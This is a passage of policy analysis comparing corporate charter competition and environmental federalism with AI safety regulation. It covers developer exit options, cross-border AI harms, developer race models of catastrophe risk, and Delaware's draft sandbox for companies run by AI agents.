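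Companies do not obviously reincorporate more often than before, though recent departures from Delaware have attracted far more attention. The voting adviser Glass Lewis reviewed 20 reincorporation proposals in the 2023 annual meeting season, 17 in 2024 and 29 in 2025 (*The State of US Reincorporation in 2025*). Santistevan and colleagues count more than 50 public companies that left Delaware in two years, or roughly 25 a year. The direction has changed more than the number, since most earlier moves were into Delaware. Of 16 later proposals unrelated to a merger, ten were to leave Delaware, six of them for Nevada and two for Texas (*The State of US Reincorporations*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

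A low rate of exit doesn't prove that exit is expensive. Most companies may be content where they are or never think about leaving. In others, managers and shareholders may not agree on a destination. *The Delaware Trap* (Anderson 2018) calls this a "governance trap" and argues that companies fall into it after their law firms steer them to Delaware.

### TripAdvisor and the price of leaving Delaware

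The TripAdvisor case shows what happens when a court makes leaving more expensive. The company was based in Massachusetts and chartered in Delaware. Its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor, held about 21% of its equity but 56% of its votes. Greg Maffei held 43% of the parent's votes and effectively controlled both companies.

In November 2022 TripAdvisor's board began to discuss moving to Nevada. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Gregory B. Maffei v. Dennis Palkon* (2025), managers told the boards of TripAdvisor and its parent company that moving would give directors more protection from personal liability and expose the companies to fewer lawsuits. They also warned that Nevada's courts were less predictable, that some investors might stay away, and that shareholders might sue over the move.

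Shareholders sued TripAdvisor and its parent over the planned move in April 2023. The companies agreed not to complete the move until the case was over, but they still held shareholder votes that June. Both votes passed because Maffei controlled the companies. Only 5.4% of TripAdvisor's other shareholders and 30.4% of the parent's supported the move.

In February 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery let *Palkon v. Maffei* go ahead. Laster (2024) reasoned that shareholders would now own shares with weaker rights to sue. Maffei and the directors gained what the other shareholders lost, because they were the people those shareholders might have sued. The defendants would therefore have to pass the state's strict fairness test.

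The defendants had argued that they had gained nothing yet because nobody was suing them for past misconduct. Laster called that distinction "piteously naive" and compared shareholders' rights to an insurance policy. If an insurer makes claims harder to collect, the policy immediately becomes less valuable, even if the customer's house hasn't burned down.

Laster would not stop the companies from leaving, but they might have had to pay for it. A company could avoid that risk in one of two ways:

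- If it had no controlling shareholder, it could explain the legal changes fully and win a shareholder vote.
- If it had one, it could get approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders.

The ruling therefore changed little for widely held companies, which needed a vote anyway, but a great deal for TripAdvisor, whose proposal had 5.4% support and so had almost no chance of winning a majority of the other shareholders.

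Laster also defended the ruling with an argument much like Ralph Winter's. He argued that if controllers could cut investors' rights by changing states, investors would demand a higher return from every Delaware company to cover the risk.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision on February 4, 2025. It read the earlier cases as applying the fairness test only when insiders had escaped liability for past conduct. It held that the effect of Nevada law on unknown future decisions was "too speculative" to count as a benefit to Maffei. It added that its approach spared Delaware judges from weighing the benefits and drawbacks of Nevada's law against those of Delaware's.

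Cleary Gottlieb's *No Exit Tax* (2025) concludes that such suits are now unlikely to succeed if a company moves on a "clear day", when the move would not relieve its insiders of any actual or threatened claim. A controller who moved a company to escape a pending lawsuit, or to prepare for a particular deal, could still face the strict test.

Laster had the better economic argument, because protection against future wrongs has value today. But a court would have found that value hard to measure. The SMU Corporate Governance Initiative estimates that TripAdvisor's shares did 0.46% worse than expected on the day it announced the plan, which is well within normal daily variation.

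By the time of the reversal, TripAdvisor had agreed to absorb its parent in a merger that ended Maffei's control. TripAdvisor became a Nevada company on April 29, 2025. Its board had first discussed the idea 29 months earlier. SMU's researchers say that the 2024 TripAdvisor ruling made it difficult for about a year for companies to leave Delaware, and that it led Texas to pass SB 29. The second claim is less certain, because the ruling on Elon Musk's pay, issued only three weeks before, may also have prompted the law. Tesla still moved to Texas while the TripAdvisor ruling was in force.

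### When a developer would give up a market

To escape a market-access rule, an AI developer has to stop selling in the place that made it, which makes financial sense only if:

cost of complying > profit from that market

The cost of complying means only what the developer would save by leaving. The figures below are invented.

| Yearly figures | Large developer, large market | Large developer, small market | Start-up, one state |
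|---|---|---|---|
| Sales there | $4 billion | $20 million | $2 million |
| Profit before compliance | $1 billion | $5 million | $200,000 |
| Cost of complying | $50 million | $8 million | $500,000 |
| Result of staying | $950 million profit | $3 million loss | $300,000 loss |
| Decision | Stay | Leave | Leave |

The developer would leave the large market only if compliance became 20 times as expensive. The small market can give the developer less reason to leave by copying a larger market's rules. If $7 million of the $8 million pays for tests and documents the larger market requires anyway, leaving would save only $1 million and the developer would stay.

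The start-up might accept a loss for a few years if it expected to grow, but it has fewer ways to cover the cost than a large company. Perault and Ramaswamy point out that many AI products are free, so their developers have no price to raise, and that large companies can draw on revenue from other businesses. They wrote before New York narrowed its bill. The three frontier laws affect few start-ups, so this problem is more relevant to broad laws like Colorado's.

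The calculation changes if a developer can sell only one version of its model nationwide. Suppose it earns $1 billion a year across the country, including $120 million in one strict state. The state's rule makes the model less useful and cuts profit by 15% wherever the developer sells the changed version. Maintaining a second version would cost $30 million a year.

| Choice | Calculation | Yearly profit |
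|---|---|---|
| Sell the changed model everywhere | $1 billion − $150 million | $850 million |
| Leave the strict state | $1 billion − $120 million | $880 million |
| Sell a separate version in the strict state | $1 billion − $18 million − $30 million | $952 million |

The developer would rather sell two versions, but if it can't, it will leave the state. Suppose two more states adopt the same rule, and the three account for $220 million of profit. Leaving all three would reduce profit to $780 million, so the developer would sell the changed model everywhere. A state acting alone therefore takes a bigger risk when its rule changes the model itself, so it has good reason to want other states to join it.

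The frontier laws are less risky for the states because developers can obey them without changing the model. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a developer can't confine the paperwork to one state, since a safety report covering only the risks in New York would probably violate New York's law. That is true, but a developer can send much the same report to every state.

Legislators can't see a developer's accounts, so they can't easily tell whether it would leave. A developer can threaten to go even if leaving would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies' past actions are therefore better evidence than their statements while lobbying.

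### Moving the headquarters or the computers

A developer that moves its headquarters can keep its customers, as it can when it reincorporates, but it may lose staff who don't want to move. The move can change the company's taxes and the employment law that applies to it, but it does not change its obligations under the frontier laws.

Developers and their allies have still raised the possibility of leaving when lobbying. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that preceded SB 53, and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill the following month, but mainly criticised it for singling out the largest models without considering how people used them. It is unclear whether the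 warning influenced his decision.

Some technology companies have left California for reasons other than AI safety laws. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters to Texas, citing a California law about schools and students' gender identity.

A developer can also put its computers in another jurisdiction without moving its engineers. xAI built a large training centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and OpenAI uses one in Abilene, Texas. Cheap land and quick access to electricity are enough to explain these choices. California's law has no exception for models trained in another state.

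Moving the work helps a developer only if a rule depends on where the work happens, as New York's does for models that a company never releases. Even then, moving only the computers might not be enough, because engineers in Manhattan could still be developing the model "in part" in New York. Copyright is a stronger example of when moving helps, since a developer may be able to train a model outside Europe and then sell it there. Lancieri and colleagues describe a trade-off between letting developers escape rules this way and fragmenting the law. If the EU extended its copyright rules to training abroad, it would cover more developers but might subject them to two conflicting laws.

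A data centre is expensive to abandon, but a developer often needs new ones and can choose a different place for each. Governments that want data centres may therefore compete harder for new ones than for existing ones.

### Withholding a product

A developer can escape a market-access rule completely by withholding its product, but this form of exit loses it customers. The best-known threat to leave came in May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Reuters reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, and Abiri cites the report as an example of companies resisting regulation. Within days Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company opened an office in Dublin later that year and announced in July 2025 that it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

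Companies have also held products back:

- **ChatGPT in Italy.** OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing their data. It restored the service after adding privacy notices and an age check.
- **Google's Bard.** Google opened this chatbot to about 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU, where Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information. Europeans got it that July.
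- **Apple Intelligence.** Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for delaying these features. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.
- **Meta's Llama models.** In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that handled images as well as text from the EU, because it found regulation there unpredictable. Its licence that September denied them to developers based in the EU, though Europeans could use products that others had built with them.

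These cases show that companies will give up some European business, at least for a while. They are weaker evidence about AI safety law, because the disputes were mostly about privacy and competition, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The companies also withheld particular products while still selling others in Europe. Delaying one feature costs Apple far less than giving up its European phone sales would, so such delays are a poor guide to whether a developer would abandon the whole market.

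We also can't completely separate lobbying from action. When a company delays a product and publicly blames a law, it loses some sales, but customers may complain to the government that passed the law, which may then weaken it. OpenAI gave up nothing when Altman made his statement, so legislators had less reason to believe it.

### Releasing the weights from elsewhere

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. A developer can publish the weights in one country and have users in all others without opening an office or signing a contract in any of them.

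The developer may still be subject to the law, since both the EU's rules and New York's can cover a model that people download. But a developer with no staff, property or paying customers in Europe has much less to fear from a European fine, because governments there have little to enforce it against.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told Italy's privacy regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In January 2025 the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order could restrict DeepSeek's app, but Italians could still download the weights of its R1 model and run them on computers other than DeepSeek's.

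Perault and Ramaswamy warn that an American developer with assets in the United States, by contrast, may be liable under New York's law if another firm offers its model there, even if the developer has no New York customers. Such a developer could leave New York's jurisdiction only if it stopped publishing its weights. The concern is mainly theoretical for small companies, since the final law covers only the largest models.

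Publishing weights also has a commercial cost, because rivals can then run the model and charge for the service. This way of leaving therefore suits a company that wants users or influence more than revenue from the model, or that earns its money another way.

### Which AI rules are as easy to leave as a charter

| Rule | How a developer gets out | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Safety commitment in a company's own charter | Amend the charter or reincorporate | Fees and, usually, a shareholder vote |
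| New York's law, for a model developed there but not sold there | Develop it in another state | Perhaps some staff and offices |
| EU copyright rules on training, if they stop at the border | Train outside Europe | Little, if it has computers elsewhere |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Keep the model in-house | Revenue from selling that model |
| State or EU duties, for downloadable weights | Publish from a place those governments can't reach | Its assets and paid business in the market |
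| State or EU duties, for a model sold as a service | Stop selling there | All its profit from the service there |

A commitment in a company's charter is as easy to leave as Delaware because it is part of corporate law. Rules that apply based on where a company trains or develops a model are nearly as easy to leave, since the developer can move that work elsewhere and keep its customers. With downloadable weights, leaving is similarly easy only for a developer that has little to lose in the market, and most of the leading American companies have a great deal to lose.

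A developer that sells its model in California, New York, Illinois and Europe can't escape the main duties in the frontier laws without giving up its customers there. But it may keep a model in-house if using it to speed up the company's own research would earn more than selling it. The EU's rules would then be much easier to avoid than their reach over sales suggests.

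## Who bears the harm when rules are weak

Competition between states is easy to defend in corporate law because shareholders bear most of the loss from a bad rule and can pay less for the shares. Many of the people a dangerous AI model could injure have never dealt with its developer, so they cannot respond to weak rules by paying less.

### What the charter studies left out

Bad corporate law can harm other people too. Suppose a company has $100 million in assets and owes its lenders $90 million, so its shares are worth $10 million. It moves to a state whose law lets managers take a bigger gamble, and they take one that is equally likely to leave the company with $130 million or $50 million.

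| Value in $ million | Before the gamble | Expected value after it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 10 | 20 |
| Lenders | 90 | 70 |
| Whole company | 100 | 90 |

The gamble destroys $10 million of value, but the shares double in price, so an event study would count the move as a success.

Lenders who expect a company to gamble can charge it more interest or forbid the gambles in the loan contract. Workers can ask for higher pay at a risky company, though most know less about its finances than a bank does. A stranger injured by the company's product has no chance to bargain.

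The event studies and the comparisons of Tobin's q did not measure effects on workers, creditors or the public. This gap is tolerable in corporate law, since most other law applies wherever a company is chartered. It would be serious for AI safety rules, which exist mainly to protect people outside the company.

### When costs and benefits fall in different places

Suppose a rule costs 10 and prevents expected harm of 50, spread evenly over 20 states. The rule is worth having because its net gain is 40. But each state gets only 2.5 of the benefit. A state that paid the whole cost would lose 7.5, so no state would adopt the rule alone. If all 20 split the cost, each would pay 0.5 and come out 2 ahead.

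The problem remains if every state has its own developer to regulate. If all 20 states adopted the rule, each would pay 10 and avoid harm of 50. But any one state could then drop its rule, save 10 and suffer only 2.5 of extra harm, so an agreement between the states would be hard to keep.

States can also adopt rules that are too strict. Suppose a stricter rule costs 60 and prevents 50 in harm that would have been spread evenly across 20 states, but the whole cost falls on a developer based in another of those states. A state that adopts the rule gains 2.5 and pays nothing, while the 20 states together lose 10.

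| Rule | Who pays | Cost to the deciding state | Benefit to it | Its choice | Effect of the rule on all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 10, prevents 50 | The deciding state | 10 | 2.5 | Reject | Gain of 40, which they miss |
| Costs 10, prevents 50 | All 20 equally | 0.5 | 2.5 | Adopt | Gain of 40 |
| Costs 60, prevents 50 | A developer elsewhere | 0 | 2.5 | Adopt | Loss of 10 |

In general, a state that considers only its own residents adopts a rule when:

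its share of the benefit × harm prevented > its share of the cost × total cost

If the two shares are equal, the state makes the right choice for everyone. A market-access rule could come close to this if the developer passed the cost on to customers everywhere. Each of the 20 states would then bear a cost of 0.5 for the good rule and adopt it, and a cost of 3 for the bad rule and reject it. But if the developer's owners and staff absorb the cost, it falls mostly on the few places where they live.

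Most of the leading American developers are headquartered in California, and none in Illinois. Illinois has the stricter law, as this reasoning predicts. But California acted first even though it had more to lose, and three similar laws are too few to test the idea.

### What economists expected of pollution rules

Pollution is the field in which researchers have studied these problems most closely. In 1988 the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, modelled local governments that compete for investment. Each government chooses a tax on capital and a standard for local environmental quality. More investment raises wages, but attracting it may mean lower taxes or dirtier air. Oates and Schwab found that competition leads to the best standard for society if three conditions hold:

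- The harm stays where the people who set the standard live.
- Residents are alike, so a majority does not sacrifice a minority's interests.
- The tax on capital only covers the cost of the public services it uses.

The condition about tax matters because a town may keep a weak standard to avoid losing tax revenue, even when a stricter one would be better overall. Suppose a town's residents would pay $3 million for cleaner air, but the stricter standard would drive away a factory and cost them $2 million in wages. They should choose the cleaner air. But if the factory also pays $2 million more in tax than it costs the town in services, driving it away would cost the residents $4 million in total, so they keep the dirty air. Society doesn't necessarily lose the $2 million in tax, because another town could collect it.

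The law professor Richard Revesz used this model to argue against the view that competition between states justifies federal minimum standards. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997) compares a state to a shop that sells the right to locate there. Competition between sellers is normally good for society, so anyone who thinks this market is different has to explain why.

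Revesz accepts that real states can depart from the model, but argues that their standards may be too strict as well as too lax. A company with enough market power can get a state to set a standard that is too lax, while a state with market power can impose one that is too strict. To correct a standard that is too strict, Congress would need to set a maximum instead of a minimum. Revesz adds that federal pollution standards would not end the competition, because states could compete with lower taxes or weaker rules of other kinds.

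Daniel Esty objected that states act strategically, unlike the many small sellers in a textbook market, and Kirsten Engel thought the assumption of perfect competition did not fit states. Revesz replied that neither had shown why imperfect competition would usually lead to too little regulation. This is a fair reply to a general argument for federal minimum standards, but it does not show that state standards are about right.

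Revesz is much more worried about pollution that crosses state lines, and considers it a compelling reason for federal rules where states can't easily bargain with one another. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, distinguishes this problem from a race to the bottom. A state might insist on clean air at home while encouraging factories to build tall chimneys near its downwind border. Its neighbours would breathe the smoke even though the state hadn't lowered its standards to attract factories.

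The federal Clean Air Act of 1970 judged states by the air within their borders, which encouraged them to meet the standard by using tall chimneys to send pollution elsewhere. Revesz reports that the United States had two chimneys taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. Later rules on chimney height reduced the problem.

### What states and polluters did

Researchers disagree about whether states weaken their standards to compete. Konisky (2007) studied how strictly each state enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. In a race to the bottom, a state would relax its enforcement when its economic rivals were more lenient and ignore stricter ones. Konisky found that states did respond to their rivals, but not in this lopsided way.

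Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found more support for the theory in laws that forbid state agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law does. Competition with neighbouring states and with a wider group of economic peers helped explain which states adopted these laws and when. The two results are compatible, because a legislature can limit future rules without changing how inspectors enforce existing ones. Both studies cover states subject to a federal minimum, so neither can show how far standards would have fallen without one.

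There is stronger evidence that strict rules affect where industry grows. Under the Clean Air Act, plants face tougher rules in "nonattainment" counties, where the air fails a federal standard. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, Greenstone compared the growth of plants in these counties with growth elsewhere from 1972 to 1987. The comparison controlled for permanent differences between plants and for shocks to a whole industry or county. Relative to other counties, nonattainment counties lost about 590,000 jobs and $37 billion of capital in polluting industries.

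That is a large loss for particular places but a modest one for American manufacturing. Legal Planet's *Jobs and Environmental Regulation* (2022) gives a figure of about 40,000 jobs a year out of 17 million, or roughly 0.2%. The loss is also relative, so it may include jobs that moved between the two groups of counties. If the groups were equally large and 295,000 jobs moved from one to the other, the gap would be 590,000, though the country had lost none.

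Major air polluters tend to locate where the wind will carry their pollution into another state. In *Gone with the Wind* (2016), a summary of their study for the American Journal of Political Science, Monogan, Konisky and Woods compare these polluters with producers of hazardous waste, which need similar sites but whose waste the wind can't carry away. The sample had 16,211 air polluters and 20,536 waste-producing sites, according to *Air polluters more likely to locate near downwind state borders* (2017). The odds that a facility was an air polluter were 22.4% lower at a state's farthest upwind point than at its downwind border. If 44 of every 100 facilities at the downwind border were air polluters, about 38 of every 100 would be at the farthest upwind point.

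Power plants often stand near borders simply because they need water and many borders follow rivers. To account for this, *Downwind and Out* (Morehouse and Rubin, 2021) compared how much of each plant's home county lay downwind and upwind of the plant. If companies chose sites only for water, coal and rail access, the downwind area should be the smaller one about half the time. Gas plants served as a check, because they pollute much less and have little reason to avoid regulators.

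| Where the downwind area is smaller than the upwind area | Expected by chance | 515 coal plants | 1,258 gas plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home county | 50% | 57.7% | 48.7% |
| Home state | 50% | 54.2% | 45.7% |
| Both | 25% | 35.3% | 24.6% |

The county figure for coal means that about 40 more plants than expected were located where their smoke would soon leave the county. A gap this large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The test can't show whether companies or local officials chose the sites, and most of the plants would probably have been built in much the same places anyway. But even a few plants could do a lot of harm elsewhere. In the published version, Morehouse and Rubin (2026) estimate that half of coal plants' emissions leave the state within six hours.

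Studies of rivers also find more pollution where the harm falls on neighbours. *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (2005) found that water quality was 4% worse downstream of American states that ran their own pollution programmes, at a cost of $17 million a year. In *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017) used Brazil's redrawing of county borders to compare the same stretches of river when they were near a border and when they were not. They found that pollution rose as a river approached the border where it left a county.

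The pollution evidence is therefore stronger for governments exporting harm to their neighbours than for governments racing to the bottom. A government may leave its neighbours exposed to pollution even if no company has threatened to move.

### AI harms that stay close to the user

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote for an international group of governments, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Sorting them by where the harm falls is more useful for predicting how governments will behave.

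| Type of harm | Who suffers | Likely error if one state decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| An unreliable or biased service | Mostly customers and people near them | Small, or too strict if outsiders pay |
| Fraud, fake images, cyberattacks | Victims in any country | Too weak, if the state pays for safeguards that mostly protect others |
| A pandemic or loss of control over AI | Potentially everyone | Too weak, unless its own losses alone justify the rule |

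Local harm most closely fits Oates and Schwab's model. If a screening tool wrongly rejects tenants in Chicago, both the victims and the voters who can demand a rule live in Illinois. The state may still get the rule wrong because bystanders have little political influence, but there is no large harm to other states for it to ignore. Illinois could be too strict if a developer in another state paid the cost of complying. It would have less reason to be too strict if its own landlords had to pay more for the tool or lost access to it.

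A rule that covers only local uses can still affect the safety of the underlying model. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it for customers. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. If the law sets a low minimum for the specialist alone, the developer can do less on safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference.

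A numerical example of their simplest case shows how safety can fall. Each unit of safety brings in 4 in revenue, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

1. Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, because a further unit would cost more than the 2 it would earn. The product has a safety level of 2, and the developer's profit is 4 − 1 = 3.
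2. The law then requires the specialist to sell a product with a safety level of at least 1.6.
3. The developer adds nothing. The specialist has to add all 1.6 units, and the developer's profit rises to 3.2.
4. The specialist still earns 3.2 − 2.56 = 0.64, so it stays in business. The law has reduced safety from 2 to 1.6.

The example holds the revenue split fixed and assumes that everyone obeys the law. In practice, a developer's reputation or a demanding customer might prevent the drop. Still, the example gives reason for caution about Frazier's proposal to leave the use of AI to the states and its development to Congress, because if Congress did nothing, weak state rules on use could make the general AI model less safe. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimums for both companies can prevent this and even leave both better off.

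### Misuse that crosses borders

A fraudster in one country can use a model from a second country to imitate the relative of someone in a third. The victim's government may have no power over either the fraudster or the sale of the model. The developer's government has power over the developer, but most of the people its rules would protect live abroad. This resembles the example in which one state pays 10 and receives 2.5.

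How far a safety rule helps people abroad depends on what it makes the developer do:

- **Changing the model itself.** If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, potential victims everywhere benefit, provided that it sells the same version everywhere.
- **Protecting the weights.** Better security against theft also helps everyone, because a thief could use a stolen model against people in any country.
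- **Publishing information.** Readers in any country can use a published safety framework.
- **Changing the local service.** An age check for users in one state, or a complaints office there, mostly helps people in that state.

A state that counts only its residents has too little reason to demand the first three, unless developers elsewhere pay for them. In that case, its market-access rule may be the main protection for people elsewhere. Several states might each gain from such a rule and wait for another to pass it, although a state that would lose little by passing it has little reason to wait.

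Legislators could also repeat the mistake of the tall chimneys. Suppose a state required a model to refuse dangerous requests only from users in that state. A developer could comply by checking each user's location, but a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a hospital in the state. Requiring the model to refuse such requests everywhere would better protect both the state's residents and everyone else.

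### Large accidents and shared hazard

For the largest accidents, a state's own share of the harm may be enough to justify a rule. If the rule in the 20-state example prevented harm of 500 instead of 50, each state would gain 25, so any one of them would be willing to pay the full cost of 10. But a single state can rarely prevent that much harm, because a developer it can't regulate might cause the same accident.

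*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for companies. Three developers start with AI that can automate programming work on AI and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A faster developer is more likely to win a commercial prize but has less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any of the three wipes out what all three stood to gain. Each developer counts only its own loss, so it ignores two-thirds of the loss its speed could cause the group.

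Gan compares the race with a common rule that sets the pace for all three, and also removes each cause of the race separately:

| Situation in the model | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts the full risk it adds, but speed still helps win the prize | About 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize, but each counts a third of the risk | 55 months | 12% |
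| A common rule sets the pace | 69 months | 6% |

Making each developer liable for all the risk it creates would help a great deal, but developers would still have a reason to hurry to win the prize. If one developer slows down on its own, it achieves much less than a rule that binds every developer, because its rivals slow down only partially. A state that slowed only the developers it could regulate would have a similar problem.

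Rules that require safety work without limiting speed also have a limited effect in the model. If every developer had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racers would put more into research as well, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The laws in California, New York and Illinois don't limit speed either, so on this model they would reduce the danger without ending the race.

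These percentages depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the developers would race at that speed. No strength would produce the assumed speed if the race took less than about 13 months, or if the risk at full speed were below about 12%. With a risk of 25%, ending the contest for speed still closes 69% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with more than 90% in the main case.

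The model's common rule also maximises only the developers' own gains. Gan leaves out the losses of people outside the companies, which would favour a slower pace, and the benefits customers would get from faster progress, which would favour a faster one. So 69 months isn't an estimate of what society should want.

An earlier model treats regulation more cautiously, partly because it counts fewer victims. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, let developers skip safety work to move faster, at the risk of a disaster that costs them everything they have earned. If a careless developer is 1.5 times as fast and the race is short, the results depend on the probability of disaster:

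- **Below 33%,** the developers as a group do better by taking the risk, so a rule against it would make them worse off.
- **Between 33% and 78%,** they would do better if everyone were careful, but competition makes them careless. A rule helps.
- **Above 78%,** the danger is great enough that they choose to be careful without a rule.

In the main version of Han and colleagues' model, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. They report similar results when the other racers suffer too, but neither version includes harm to people outside the race. A government that included those losses would want safety rules at risks well below 33%. For example, a 10% chance of a disaster might be a reasonable gamble for a company's owners but not for people in the city around its laboratory.

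### Why nobody can price a catastrophe afterwards

Shareholders can account for bad corporate law in advance by paying less for shares, but people at risk from a large AI accident would have to rely mainly on compensation afterwards. A developer can't pay out more than it owns, and no payment can compensate people who have died. If an accident killed enough people or destroyed enough institutions, there might be no working court to hear a claim.

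Governments also can't learn from catastrophes the way they learn from ordinary accidents. If weak rules carry a 1% yearly chance of disaster and strict rules halve it, the chance of a decade without disaster is about 90% under weak rules and 95% under strict ones. After such a decade, the weak rules would look like a success, and governments that had spent money on strict rules would have little to show for it.

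Safety rules for such accidents therefore have to work before anyone is hurt. Any penalty for breaking them would have to be large enough to influence the developer, and legislators would have to set it without a record of past losses to base it on.

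## What governments gain from competing, and who can overrule them

Even a government that can push harm onto its neighbours may have little reason to weaken its rules unless it gains something by attracting companies. Delaware collects over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, in taxes and fees from the more than two million companies that have their legal home there, according to Spotlight Delaware, a local news site. (Justin Fox's lower figure of 26.6% may leave out some of the fees.) The total comes to roughly $2,000 per resident, and most of the companies that pay it do their business elsewhere.

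No government earns money like this from AI safety rules. New York charges large developers only for the cost of administering its law. A government that was lenient with AI developers would have to benefit in some other way.

### What lenient AI rules could bring in

Jobs are the most obvious benefit. Suppose a developer employs 5,000 people in California who each earn $500,000 and pay 10% of that in state income tax. The state collects $250 million a year from them and would lose that money if they left. But California's safety law probably covers the developer wherever it has its offices, so weakening the law would give the company little extra reason to stay. A governor might still avoid strict laws for fear of annoying executives, who could leave for a combination of reasons.

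Data centres bring in property tax, and some counties have come to depend on it. States compete hard for them, mostly with tax breaks. Virginia gave up $928 million in sales tax on data-centre equipment in the 2023 fiscal year, according to its legislature's audit commission. A developer that builds in Virginia saves on tax but still owes the same safety duties in New York and Illinois. A state that wants data centres can therefore attract them better with offers such as cheap electricity and quick permits than with a weak safety law.

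Politicians also like their state to look modern. When Delaware's legislature backed a test of AI agents in corporate governance, Senator Stephanie Hansen said it would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. Politicians can have this motive even if no company moves, and it can lead them to favour strict rules as easily as lenient ones. California's politicians, for example, have presented their safety law as a model for the country.

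### A company with an AI agent in charge

One Delaware proposal involves both the state's interest in charter fees and the regulation of AI. State officials want to create a type of company called the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, managed by an AI agent, which is software that makes decisions and acts on them without routine human supervision. An owner would form an AIC by filing a certificate in Delaware, as founders do with other companies.

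The project began with *HJR 7*, a resolution in which the Delaware General Assembly directed the state's AI Commission to work with the secretary of state to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents. Both houses passed it within five days, and Governor Matt Meyer signed it on July 23, 2025. In April 2026, the investor Mark Cuban wrote on X that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a type of digital currency. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the project. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the project.

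The draft bill of June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), sets out how the test would work:

1. A company or other entity organised in Delaware applies to a committee. It describes the risks to the public and lists the state laws, regulations and licences it wants to be free of.
2. The secretary of state asks the agencies that enforce those rules whether they agree. An agency can refuse to waive its own rules.
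3. The committee normally decides within 30 days.
4. An approved applicant forms an AIC and becomes its only member, which in practice means its owner. It must put in enough cash to meet a minimum set by the secretary of state.
5. The agent runs the business for up to 24 months and records every action it takes. The owner must be able to shut it down.

The sandbox would last 30 months. An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do, from writing code to defending lawsuits. When asked, Zeberkiewicz conceded that this could include running a small nuclear power plant, but doubted that a company would try it.

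### How far the owner would be protected

Under the draft, the owner of an AIC, like the owner of any limited liability company, would not owe the company's debts. Nobody could hold the owner responsible by arguing that the AIC was merely the owner's tool or agent, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time. But the owner would be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or if it knowingly or carelessly let the AIC go beyond its stated purpose. The draft counts conduct the owner should have known was illegal as a willful violation.

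In an ordinary company, a human manager who injures someone can be personally liable. An AIC has no human manager, so an injured person would have one fewer defendant to sue. Suppose an AIC has $1 million and its agent causes $20 million in damage. If the liability shield works, the victims recover 5% of their losses. They might get more by arguing that $1 million was too little for such a risky business, because the draft requires "sufficient capital for the businesses in which it is engaged". The draft allows an AIC to buy insurance but doesn't require it.

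Only entities can apply to the sandbox, so during the test each AIC would belong to a company, partnership or trust. That owner's own limits on liability would give the people behind it a second layer of protection.

The draft does help victims in one respect. Courts would presume that an agent knows whatever it can work out from its training and abilities, and that it intends the consequences a prudent person would foresee. An AIC therefore could not easily defend itself by saying that nobody knows what the software intended.

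The draft may also undo part of the protection it gives the owner. The owner must add money whenever the AIC falls below the required level of capital, and creditors can enforce that duty. A $20 million judgment would leave the AIC far below that level, so the owner might have to pay for the accident. But another clause frees the owner from paying the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and a court would have to decide which clause prevails. The law professor Ann Lipton has questioned whether an AIC would give owners the intended protection, according to Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*.

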